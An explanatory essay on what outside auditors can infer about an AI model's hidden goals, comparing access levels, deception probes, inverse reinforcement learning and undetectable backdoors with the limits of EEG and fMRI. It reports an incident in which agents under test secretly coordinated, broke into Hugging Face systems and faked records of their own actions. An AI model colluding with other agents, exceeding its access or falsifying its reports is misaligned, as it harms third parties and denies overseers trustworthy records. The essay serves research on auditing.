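# What the limits of brain measurement teach about auditing AI models from outside

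## What outside auditors can see of an AI model, and what scanners can see of a brain

An external audit of an AI model is an examination by people who do not work for the company that built it. Auditors may want to know how often the model makes mistakes, whether it treats groups of people differently, or whether it could help somebody build a weapon. It is harder to find out what goals the model has. Training can leave a model with a hidden objective, which is a goal or tendency that shapes its behaviour but that it does not disclose when asked. An auditor looking for one usually has the model's answers to work with, and perhaps a few internal numbers that the company has agreed to share.

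Neuroscientists have worked under similar limits since the nineteenth century. They try to infer what a brain computes from behaviour, scalp voltages, blood flow and the effects of injury, mostly without seeing individual cells. Some of their inferences held up and others failed badly, and they have argued at length about which conclusions they can draw from their instruments. AI researchers have the advantage of being able to plant a goal in a model, give the model to auditors, and check whether the auditors find it.

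### From text to numbers and back

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. It first converts each token of the text into a list of 8,192 numbers, then passes these lists through 80 layers. Each layer adds some information from earlier tokens to a token's list, then does further arithmetic on the result. These calculations use about 70 billion numbers called weights, which Meta has published. The weights are set during training and don't change with the text. The list that a layer computes for one token is called an activation, and it depends on the text.

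After the last layer, the model turns the list for the latest token into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula converts the logits to probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process for the next one.

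At each step, a reader of the output sees one token, while the model computes some 128,000 logits and, across its 80 layers, about 655,000 activation numbers. Nobody can read the activations directly, so researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that takes them as input and reports a property such as lying. In a typical example, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, used transcripts in which four open models, including Llama, judged whether statements were true, under instructions either to tell the truth or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and misjudged a statement that it otherwise judged correctly. The researchers trained the probe on labelled replies and tested it on statements not used in training.

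For each layer, Goyal and colleagues averaged the activations over all the tokens of a reply, compressed the average to 256 numbers, and gave the result to their probes. The full activations for a 300-token reply from Llama contain about 2.5 million numbers per layer. An activation summary is anything derived from activations that carries less information than they do. Outside auditors who get access to a model's internals may well receive them in this form.

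Researchers usually grade a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. For example, three lies and three honest replies make nine pairs of a lie and an honest reply. If a probe scores the lie higher in eight of them, its AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. With the most data and the deepest access, the probes of Goyal and colleagues averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie in their training data but only 0.67 on other kinds.

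AUROC also doesn't account for how rare the positive cases are. A detector might catch 90% of lies and wrongly flag 5% of honest replies. If the model it monitors lies once in a thousand replies, each thousand replies will produce about 50 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 correct flags, so fewer than one flag in fifty will be correct.

### Levels of access

Software testers have long used the terms "black-box" and "white-box". Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) applied them to AI audits in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* and added the term "outside-the-box" for access to information about how a company made and deployed the model.

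| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs, usually through an API (an interface for programs) | Run test questions, write hostile prompts, search automatically for prompts that cause failures |
| Grey-box | Also some internal signals, such as logits or selected activations | Read off how likely an answer is, use those likelihoods to guide a search for failures, train probes on the activations supplied |
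| White-box | The weights and activations, with the power to change them | Compute which changes to an input would cause a failure, disturb activations directly, trace mechanisms, disable parts, train the model further |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, results of the company's own tests | Trace a fault to its origin in the data, check the company's methods, aim new tests at gaps |

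Even access to token probabilities, the first step up from black-box access, makes a practical difference. If a model gives some dangerous answer with probability 0.001, an auditor who can only sample will need about a thousand tries, on average, to see it once, while an auditor with the token probabilities can calculate that 0.001 from a single pass over the answer.

Researchers define these labels differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples, as a white-box technique. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, place fine-tuning on the auditor's own data under grey-box access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, use "white-box" to cover training data and development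 documents too. Their report is from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, and was written with support from Google. Readers therefore learn little from an audit that reports "grey-box access" unless it also lists the signals the auditor could see.

Charnock and colleagues try to fix this with three packages, each combining access to the model, information about it and time to work. AL1 is black-box access, including the model's written reasoning and versions of the model without its safety training. AL2 adds fine-tuning, control over how the software picks tokens, and the logarithms of the token probabilities. AL3 adds full activations and gradients. A gradient measures how much a small change in each number would change a result. Their general definition of grey-box access mentions activations, but their list for AL2 omits them. AL3 is therefore the first level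 that would give an auditor something comparable to a brain scan, and they describe it as experimental. As far as public documents showed in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model.

### Why queries may not be enough

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access cannot support a rigorous audit, mainly because there are too many possible inputs to test. With a vocabulary the size of Llama's, there are roughly 10^255 possible fifty-token prompts. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of them and has to guess which ones matter. Querying the model can show that a failure exists by producing it, but no finite number of queries can guarantee that there are no failures unless the auditor adds an assumption.

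An auditor can reasonably assume that real use will resemble the test. If the auditor draws 3,000 prompts at random from real use and finds no failure, the failure rate in that use is below about one in a thousand, with 95% confidence. This result is useful for ordinary faults, but it may be of very little use for detecting a hidden objective, because the behaviour can depend on a condition that the sample does not contain. For instance, a backdoor is behaviour that occurs only when the input contains a particular trigger, and Casper and colleagues list backdoors among the failures that black-box tests do not reliably catch.

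Their other complaints are more practical. Evaluators choose the queries, so their habits bias the results. A developer that has information about the test can adjust the model's answers on it without fixing the underlying fault. The auditor cannot separate the model from the filters around it, so a refusal may come from the model or from a filter that blocked the prompt. Asking the model to explain itself helps little, since the reasons language models give tend not to match the process that produced the answer. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is another reason to examine the model's internals.

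Access to a model's activations gives an auditor a kind of evidence that transcripts can't provide. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who worries that a model panders to users' politics. By querying the model, the auditor can only collect examples in which it does not pander. Access to activations also lets the auditor train a classifier to tell conservative users from liberal ones. If no classifier can do this, the model has no information about the user's politics to act on, even for prompts that nobody tried. In practice, the auditor will have tried only a few classifiers, and a probe may fail just because it is weak.

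Google took the opposite view in 2021, when it lobbied the European Union over the draft AI Act. It wrote that testing inputs and outputs would always be a better check on performance than access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Security is a better argument for limiting access. An outsider can work out a model's size and parts of its architecture from log-probabilities alone, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge, and activations and gradients expose more. One answer is to let auditors run any analysis they like on the company's servers without letting them copy the weights, which Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access. Another is a secure room on the company's premises, modeled on nuclear inspections.

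Three of the people who wrote *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* worked at Apollo Research, an organisation that carries out such audits, so part of the case for deeper access comes from people who would use it. The counting argument does not depend on who makes it. How much deeper access helps in practice varies with the task. Goyal and colleagues found deeper access decisive for catching manipulated answers and nearly useless for measuring a fairness gap.

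### Three ways to measure a brain

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages between electrodes on the scalp, using anywhere from a couple of dozen to a few hundred. The voltages are only tens of microvolts, and they arise when many thousands of neighbouring nerve cells receive input at about the same time. EEG follows changes from one millisecond to the next, but the skull blurs the signal, so researchers can often locate its source only to within centimetres. They use EEG to infer when the brain responds to something and to recognise states such as sleep and seizures.

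Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen that occur when nearby neurons become more active. The scanner records one value per voxel, a small block typically two or three millimetres on a side that holds hundreds of thousands of neurons. It takes a second or two to image the whole brain, and the blood response peaks about five seconds after the neural activity. Researchers hope to learn which regions take part in a task and, from the pattern across voxels, what a person is seeing, remembering or intending.

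Lesion studies record what a person can no longer do after a stroke, an injury or surgery. Researchers use them to try to find out what a part of the brain is needed for, which neither EEG nor fMRI can show alone. The damage may measure millimetres or many centimetres, and it follows blood vessels or the path of the injury rather than the borders between functions. Researchers often test patients months or years later, when the rest of the brain may have adapted. In 1861 the French surgeon Paul Broca described a patient who could say little more than "tan" and who turned out to have damage in the left frontal lobe. Broca inferred that speech depends on that area.

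Each has a rough counterpart in AI. Activations averaged over a whole reply resemble a scan, because one value represents many. Ablation, the deliberate disabling of part of a model, resembles a lesion but is far more controlled, because the researcher can choose the part, run the same text with and without it, and then restore it. Physics and medical ethics prevent neuroscientists from measuring most single cells in living human brains, whereas an auditor's access to activations depends on an agreement with a company that could supply every one of them exactly.

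### What auditors get today

Outside evaluation of AI models is a young field. Hurel and colleagues name, among others, Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly pursue their own goals, and METR, which measures how much of a long task an AI can carry out. Governments also have institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues interpret it as a scale, with AL1 as the minimum, AL2 as the state of the art, and AL3 as something beyond it, though they say the Code leaves room for other interpretations. The Code is more specific about time, treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of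 two Anthropic models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, got about a week. The Code is also optional. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, and the European Commission could itself demand access to models from 2 August 2026.

In the United States, six companies have agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). None of the dated commitments covers what the auditors may see, which could matter more than hiring them when the question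 is about a model's goals.

The most detailed public account of an outside investigation concerns a breach in July 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks found a way to communicate with one another and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let in three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits and worked on seven questions agreed in advance: which models took part, their instructions, actions, reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and whether the test itself had contributed.

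The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. Anyone trying to learn the agents' goals would want those three questions answered first.

The researchers could not query the main model, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own staff as well. They could not search OpenAI's systems either, but they could ask for data, and OpenAI supplied more each time they asked. They ended up with 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. The agents had faked some of the records of their own actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts. There was far too much material for three people to read, so much of the reading was done by AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved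 in the breach. OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the scope and terms of the work, but Wijk and colleagues state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. Separately, OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

This arrangement fits none of the rows in the table. The investigators could not query the main model, so they had less than black-box access to it, but they had the written reasoning and could talk to nine OpenAI researchers, which an ordinary black-box auditor cannot do. Their two main sources contained no activations. The access was still generous by the standards of the field, and Wijk and colleagues call it an excellent precedent.

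Arrangements like these will probably become more common in 2027, as the newly hired auditors start work. Some will have a week to prompt a model, and others may see its activations or summaries of them. The public will ask all of them whether the model has goals that its makers did not intend. Which conclusions about a model's goals does each level of access support?

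## Whether behaviour alone can show what a system's goal is

Suppose a coding assistant recommends one company's cloud services more often than their price and quality justify. An auditor with black-box access puts thousands of questions to it, confirms the pattern, and reports that the model has the goal of promoting the company. (Researchers have planted narrow loyalties much like this one in models.) The auditor's claim could mean any of these:

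- The model tends to bring the result about. The more people use it, the more the company sells.
- The model contains a representation of the company's interests, and this representation steers its choices.
- The best description of the model's behaviour is that it maximises a reward, and the company's sales add to that reward.

A model can raise a company's sales without any internal representation of the company's interests. A model trained on text full of praise for the company may simply repeat that praise, and would probably keep recommending a service that had started to lose the company money. A model guided by the company's interests would stop recommending that service, and might also help in other ways, such as exaggerating a rival's faults. An engineer can often write down a reward function that fits a model's choices even if nothing inside the model corresponds to it.

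An auditor can query a model to measure what it tends to bring about, at least for the kinds of input tested. It is much less clear that querying can show what steers the model or what reward it is maximising.

### Identifiability

A question is identifiable if the available observations fit only one answer. A scale that shows the combined weight of two parcels, for example, doesn't identify the weight of either. More data of the same kind can't fix this, because weighing the parcels together a thousand times only gives a more accurate total. Taking one parcel off the scale would settle the matter. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), one consequence for research on AI models is that explanations that fit the known data equally well can be expected to disagree, perhaps wildly, about new data.

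*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) applies the idea to tests of language models. By this definition, a test can verify a hypothesis about a model's alignment only if every other hypothesis would give a different probability for at least one possible test record. The main theorem concerns two models that respond identically to every input in the test but differently to some input outside it. Every possible test record is equally likely for both models, so no analysis of the record can tell them apart better than chance. A longer test can tell some of these pairs apart, but any finite test can leave others that it cannot distinguish.

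The proof is short because Santos-Grueiro assumes from the start that such a pair exists. So the theorem doesn't show how often training produces models that behave well on a test and badly elsewhere, and someone who thinks this is rare can accept the theorem without much worry. Santos-Grueiro also grants that behavioural tests are useful, because they find specific failures and put limits on how often a model misbehaves under the conditions tested.

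*Learning human preferences*, a post about what it means to know an agent, uses "black-box knowledge" for a full map from inputs to outputs, good enough to predict the agent in any circumstances. No auditor will ever have such a map of a language model. If one did, no inputs would be left untested and the problem in the theorem would disappear, but work on inverse reinforcement learning suggests that the auditor still would not know the model's goal.

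### Many rewards fit one policy

In reinforcement learning, an engineer specifies a reward and trains an agent to maximise it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and tries to recover the reward. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the example of driving. It is hard to specify exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign, so an engineer might prefer to record human drivers and infer what weights would explain their driving.

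Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied the problem for an agent that moves among a finite number of states. In each state the agent picks an action, which determines the probability of each next state. Its policy specifies an action for every state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total of discounted reward.

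Their central result is a test of whether a given reward fits. Suppose the agent takes action 1 in every state. This policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action *a*,

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

R is the list of rewards, one per state. P₁ and Pₐ are tables of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the two actions, and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying R by (I − γP₁)⁻¹ gives the value of each state, which is the discounted total reward the agent will collect from there if it sticks to its policy. The inequality requires that the agent could never do better by taking another action once and then returning to its policy.

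For instance, suppose an agent lives in a corridor of three rooms and always goes left. Going left in the left-hand room, or right in the right-hand room, leaves it where it is. Let the rewards for each step spent in the left, middle and right rooms be *l*, *m* and *r*, and let γ be 0.9. The condition then becomes three inequalities: *l* ≥ *m*, 1.9*l* ≥ 0.9*m* + *r*, and 0.9*l* + 0.1*m* ≥ *r*.

Rewards of 10, 0 and 0 satisfy all of them, and describe an agent rewarded only in the left-hand room. But 10, 0 and 8 also work. The right-hand room is then nearly as rewarding, but an agent that starts there will still leave, because staying for ever is worth 80 and leaving is worth 89. Rewards of 10, 8 and 0 fit too. So do 0, 0 and 0, since every policy is equally good for an agent that gets no reward anywhere. All these agents behave identically in the corridor, so even watching them for ever would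 not show which rewards each one has.

Ng and Russell called this degeneracy. For example, the all-zero reward fits every policy in every environment. To choose among the rewards that fit, they favoured those for which the observed policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin, and those that are small and nonzero in few states. In the corridor, a suitable mix of these preferences selects 10, 0 and 0, which is wrong if the true rewards are 10, 0 and 8. The preferences make the calculation give a single answer, but they are not evidence that the agent has that reward.

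### When the agent may also plan badly

Everything so far assumes that the agent is good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were thinking of an AI that has to infer people's preferences from their behaviour, even though people forget things, plan badly and hold false beliefs. But they use only the agent's policy in their argument, so it applies equally to a person trying to learn what an AI wants.

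An agent can be modelled as a reward and a planner. The planner is the method that turns a reward into a policy, and it contains all of the agent's competence and biases. The observer is assumed to know the environment and the whole policy, which is the most that watching the agent could reveal. A planner and a reward are compatible with the policy if the planner, given that reward, produces it. The observer sees only the combined effect of the two and cannot separate the planner's contribution from the reward's.

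At least three very different pairs are compatible with an agent that always goes left:

| Planner | Reward | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Take the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for going left, 0 for going right | Goes left |
| Take the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for going left, 0 for going right | Goes left |
| Go left, whatever the reward | None | Goes left |

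An agent that always goes left may be maximising a reward for going left. It may instead have a penalty for going left and a planner that chooses the action with the lowest score. Or it may follow a fixed rule that involves no reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system's policy, by itself, does not rule out any reward. For any reward, there is a planner that ignores it and outputs the observed policy.

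Choosing the simplest explanation would not rule out the three absurd pairs in the table, because each is about as simple as a compatible pair can be. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. Running the planner on the reward in any compatible pair produces the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The three absurd pairs are also hardly more complex than the policy. To build the one in the top row, for example, a programmer takes the policy, defines the reward as 1 for whatever action the policy would take and 0 for anything else, and adds a planner that picks the action with the largest reward. This takes a few lines of code, which add very little to a policy as large as a language model's.

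Favouring simpler explanations does not distinguish a goal from its opposite either. Any planner and reward function that together produce the observed policy, including the true pair, can be changed so that every reward has the opposite sign and the planner reverses the signs back before doing anything else. The policy stays the same, and the program is barely longer.

The last step of the argument is a conjecture that the explanation people would consider reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones. A reasonable account of a person has to specify how strong each of their biases is, and these are messy. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. Views about what counts as rational also differ between cultures, and sometimes one person's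 views differ from one occasion to the next. If the conjecture is true, a preference for simplicity favours the wrong explanations. If it is false, the reasonable explanation may be among the simplest, but its opposite would be equally simple.

The argument has a technical weakness. A program's length depends on the programming language, and somebody could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann admit this and limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, a term with no agreed definition. This concession seems minor, because an observer would already have to know the true explanation to design such a language.

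Reading an agent's program does not necessarily reveal its goal. Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes an agent that presses one button until an outsider presses a button marked X, then switches to another, and switches back if the outsider presses X again. The program does nothing else except shut down at the end. The agent may want to press the button it starts with, in which case pressing X interferes with it. It may want to press the other one, in which case pressing X lets it do so. Or what it wants may change whenever somebody presses X. People can agree on what the code does and still disagree about which of these rewards the agent has. Similarly, an auditor with white-box access may find a representation that steers a model's choices, but might still not know which reward the model maximises.

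### Adding assumptions

People routinely infer each other's goals and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann think this is because people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how competently they pursue it. They also think people could not have learned all of these assumptions by observation. Economists make such an assumption explicit when they take a shopper's purchases to reveal the shopper's preferences.

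A strong enough assumption about rationality removes much of the ambiguity. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argues that researchers' use of the constant reward has given people the false impression that a reward can never be identified. In one common model, called maximum entropy, the agent takes better actions more often but keeps some randomness in its choices. With a constant reward, such an agent would go left and right in the corridor equally often, so if it goes left nine times in ten, its reward cannot be constant.

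Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much ambiguity remains for such an agent. If the policy gives every action some probability, an observer can assign any values at all to the states, and exactly one reward will fit both the values and the policy:

reward(*s*, *a*) = λ log π(*a*|*s*) + *v*(*s*) − γ × (expected *v* of the next state).

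Here π(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, λ sets how random the agent is, and *v* is the list of values. The behaviour fixes the first term but not *v*, so an observer who sees only one environment is missing one number for every state. But Cao and colleagues also showed that the observer can recover the reward, up to a constant, by watching the agent in sufficiently different environments or under two different discount factors.

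Inferences from behaviour have worked when the assumptions were right, as when colour-matching experiments pointed to three kinds of receptor in the human eye. Auditors of AI models don't know which assumptions to make. If a model leaves a security hole in one program out of fifty, an auditor who assumes that it is a skilled programmer will suspect sabotage, while one who assumes that it is careless will see an ordinary mistake from the same data. With a human programmer, the auditor could rely on long experience of how people make mistakes. That experience may be a poor guide to models, which are much better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

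### Changing the environment

Another reply is that the observer should intervene as well as watch. The two agents are indistinguishable in the original corridor, but if somebody builds a wall between the left and middle rooms, the agent with rewards of 10, 0 and 8 will head for the right-hand room, while the agent with 10, 8 and 0 will settle in the middle.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a general method. They start by setting aside differences between rewards that don't affect behaviour. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 produce the same behaviour in every possible environment, just as a price is the same in dollars or cents. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes this kind of ambiguity as having "no real consequence".

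Experiments can resolve the remaining ambiguity. First, the observer pairs the states, so that in each state the agent can either stay or move to the partner state. Its choice shows which of the two it prefers. Each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state, so seven are enough for a hundred states, and the same procedure finds the worst. Then, in every other state, the observer offers the agent a choice between staying and a gamble between the best and worst states. By adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent, the observer learns how good each state is on a scale from worst to best. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

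Amin and Singh also tried a more realistic case, in which the observer could change a maze of 100 squares only by adding walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. When the observer saw the agent in only one maze, even the best of the many versions they tried misjudged some square's reward by more than 5, on average.

The method would be hard to use on a language model. It needs few experiments, but in each one the observer has to learn what the agent would do in every state. A language model's states are texts, so a single experiment would require its response to every possible text. Amin and Singh also assume that the agent always acts optimally. Without that assumption, according to Armstrong and Mindermann, no number of environments is guaranteed to resolve the ambiguity, because some planner with a different reward will always account for the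 same behaviour.

Auditors can still borrow the idea on a small scale. With the coding assistant, they could change the prices, swap the companies' names, or describe a case in which a sale would hurt the company it seems to favour. If the model still recommends the company when a sale would hurt it, the model is probably repeating something from its training rather than pursuing the company's interests. Auditors would probably learn more from a few such tests than from thousands more questions like those that first showed the pattern.

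### Whether an audit needs more than prediction

A third reply is that auditors don't need to identify the goal. If two explanations predict the same behaviour in all circumstances, relying on the wrong one will harm nobody. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* argues that when two scientific theories make all the same predictions, either can be used for prediction, even if one is less plausible. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly treats explanations of AI models as tools for predicting and controlling them. On this view, a hospital that wants to know whether a model will reveal patients' records needs a reliable estimate of how often it does so, but doesn't need to know the model's true reward.

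This is a good reply for many audits, and it removes most of the worry about an agent that always does what it likes least. But auditors usually ask about goals because they need to predict what a model will do in situations they can't test, and they hope a guess about its goal will help them do that.

A developer may also change a model by training it further, connecting it to new tools or giving it more time to plan. In the table above, the agent with a reward for going left and the agent with a penalty for it behave identically. If a developer then corrects the second agent's planner so that it seeks high scores, that agent will go right. The explanations make the same predictions only as long as nobody modifies the planner, and improving the planner is a large part of what AI developers do.

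### What 10,000 clean answers show

An auditor who wants to predict how often a model will fail can get an upper limit from a random sample of its answers. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of finding no failures in 10,000 answers is (1 − *p*)^10,000, which equals 0.05 when *p* is about 0.0003. An auditor who finds no failures can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the model fails at most about 3 times in 10,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of failure-free trials.

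The confidence level describes the method. If the failure rate were above the limit, fewer than one in twenty such tests would find no failures. The calculation also assumes the auditor recognises every failure. An auditor who misses half of them has to double the limit, to 6 in 10,000.

A product used 100 million times a day would fail 30,000 times a day at a rate of 3 in 10,000. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the test cannot show that. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the auditor would need about 300 million answers without a failure, or three days of the product's traffic.

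A backdoor can easily stay within the limit. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever a prompt names a certain politician, who appears in one prompt in a million. A random sample of 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including such a prompt, yet at 100 million prompts a day the model will misbehave 100 times. The auditor's statement is still correct, because the limit allows 30,000 failures a day.

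The limit applies only to the kind of input the auditor sampled. If the prompts came from people chatting in English, the limit does not cover the same model running overnight as an agent with access to a company's servers. An auditor could sample that use and calculate a new limit, but can't sample uses that don't exist yet.

Auditors can do better than random sampling by searching for inputs that cause trouble, but a dishonest developer could hide those inputs. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, if secure digital signatures exist, a developer can alter a classifier so that no efficient querying will find even one input on which the altered and original versions differ. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a backdoor by accident, so the theorem matters mostly to auditors who have reason to distrust the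 developer.

Cognitive scientists also found that too many accounts of the mind fitted the same behaviour. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, this was one reason they turned to brain imaging, hoping that measurements of neural activity would narrow the choice.

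## Signals that many different causes could produce: EEG, fMRI and averaged activations

Brain imaging gave cognitive scientists new evidence, but much of it was ambiguous too. An EEG electrode or an fMRI voxel combines the activity of a great many cells into one number, and quite different activity can produce the same number. Researchers therefore face the problem of identifiability before they can study thoughts or goals, because they first have to work out what the cells were doing. An auditor who receives averaged activations has much the same problem.

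### From the scalp to the brain

If researchers knew every current in a person's brain, they could calculate the voltage at each electrode. This is the forward problem. As *From EEG Source Localization to Brain Network Analysis* sets out, it is a matrix equation, which without measurement noise comes to

y = Ls.

Here *y* is the list of readings, one per electrode, and *s* is the list of source strengths, one for each place in the brain where current might flow. Each entry in the matrix L gives the effect of one source on one electrode. Researchers calculate L from the shape of the head, the conductivity of its tissues and the positions of the electrodes, so they know it fairly well. The inverse problem is to work out *s*, which they don't know, from *y*.

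The equation holds because two sources together produce a voltage equal to the sum of the voltages each would produce alone. The German scientist Hermann von Helmholtz gave a general proof of this in *Ueber einige Gesetze der Vertheilung elektrischer Ströme in körperlichen Leitern* in 1853, with experiments on animal electricity in mind. This was some seventy years before anyone recorded a human EEG.

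Helmholtz also showed that for any set of sources inside a conductor, some set of sources on its surface would drive the same currents through anything attached to the conductor. Someone who could only attach wires to the outside couldn't tell which set was there. He added that infinitely many arrangements inside the conductor produce the same surface voltages.

EEG researchers have far more unknowns than readings. A study might use 64 electrodes and a model of the brain with 5,000 possible source locations, which gives 64 equations for 5,000 unknowns. If the researchers also don't know the direction of the current at each location, there are 15,000 unknowns. According to *Personalized tDCS for Focal Epilepsy*, adding electrodes makes a negligible difference beyond about 128.

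Magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic field from outside the head, has the same difficulty. *The effect of spatial sampling on the resolution* points out that even a complete measurement of that field would not determine the currents inside the head.

### Two sensors and three sources

A small example shows what goes wrong. Suppose there are two sensors and three sources. The first sensor picks up sources 1 and 3, and the second picks up sources 2 and 3:

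L = [1 0 1; 0 1 1], so y₁ = s₁ + s₃ and y₂ = s₂ + s₃.

Both sensors read 1. Sources 1 and 2 could be active and source 3 not active, *s* = (1, 1, 0), or only source 3 could be active, *s* = (0, 0, 1). Both patterns fit the readings exactly.

The difference between these two answers is (1, 1, −1). If sources 1 and 2 get stronger by some amount and source 3 gets weaker by the same amount, neither reading changes. The null space of L is the set of all patterns that produce no reading at all, and here it contains (1, 1, −1) and its multiples. Anyone who has one solution can add a multiple of this pattern to get another, so the full set of solutions is (*t*, *t*, 1 − *t*) for any number *t*. (A negative strength means that the current flows the other way.)

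The readings show that sources 1 and 2 are equally strong, because the first two numbers are equal in every solution. But the readings don't show whether source 3 is active.

The readings determine a weighted sum of the source strengths exactly when applying its weights to every pattern in the null space gives zero. The difference between sources 1 and 2 has weights (1, −1, 0). Applied to the null-space pattern (1, 1, −1), these give 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, so the readings determine the difference. The strength of source 3 has weights (0, 0, 1), which give −1, so the readings don't determine it.

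With 64 electrodes and 5,000 sources, the null space, which contains the source patterns that produce no signal at the electrodes, has at least 4,936 dimensions. MEG also misses some currents. In a perfectly spherical head, a current that points straight towards or away from the centre produces no magnetic field outside. *Biomagnetism* notes that a researcher can therefore add such a current to any MEG solution without changing the predicted field. EEG detects these currents but misses currents that flow in closed loops.

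### Choosing one answer

Researchers usually want one answer, so they add a rule for choosing. A common choice is the minimum-norm estimate, the solution with the smallest sum of squared strengths. This sum is 2 for (1, 1, 0) and 1 for (0, 0, 1). For (*t*, *t*, 1 − *t*) it is 2*t*² + (1 − *t*)², which is smallest at *t* = 1/3. The estimate is therefore (1/3, 1/3, 2/3), with a sum of 2/3. It fits both readings exactly but shows three active sources, when only one or two may be active.

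Real readings also contain noise, which can ruin an exact fit. Suppose one sensor reads s₁ + s₂ and another, which is slightly closer to source 2, reads s₁ + 1.01s₂. Readings of 2 and 2.01 give the answer (1, 1). If noise changes the second reading to 2.02, an error of half a percent, the answer becomes (0, 2). To limit this, researchers accept an imperfect fit. In *ASCT*, a paper on software for analysing EEG and MEG, the program looks for the sources *x* that minimise

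|Lx − y|² + λ|x|².

The first term measures how badly the sources fit the readings, and the second penalises strong sources. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts.

The paper justifies the preference for weak sources on the grounds that evolution favours organisms that save energy. This is not a very good reason to trust the estimate, because even if brains do save energy, nobody has shown that a source's energy use grows with the square of its strength. If energy use grew in proportion to strength, the solution in the example that used the least energy would be (0, 0, 1), which would use 1 unit, while the minimum-norm estimate would use 4/3.

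The rule also favours sources near the sensors. Suppose a sensor picks up a shallow source at full strength and a deep one at a fifth of its strength. If only the deep source is active, with strength 5, the sensor reads 1. The minimum-norm estimate is then about 0.96 for the shallow source and 0.19 for the deep one, which puts nearly all the activity in the wrong place. ASCT includes a correction for depth, but this adds another assumption about where the activity is likely to be.

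Researchers could also assume there is only one source, as in the first solutions to the inverse problem. In the three-source example, they would get (0, 0, 1), which is correct only if source 3 alone is active. The assumption can fail in ordinary experiments. For example, a sound activates the auditory cortex on both sides of the head, and a single source fitted to the readings can end up near the middle, where neither response occurred.

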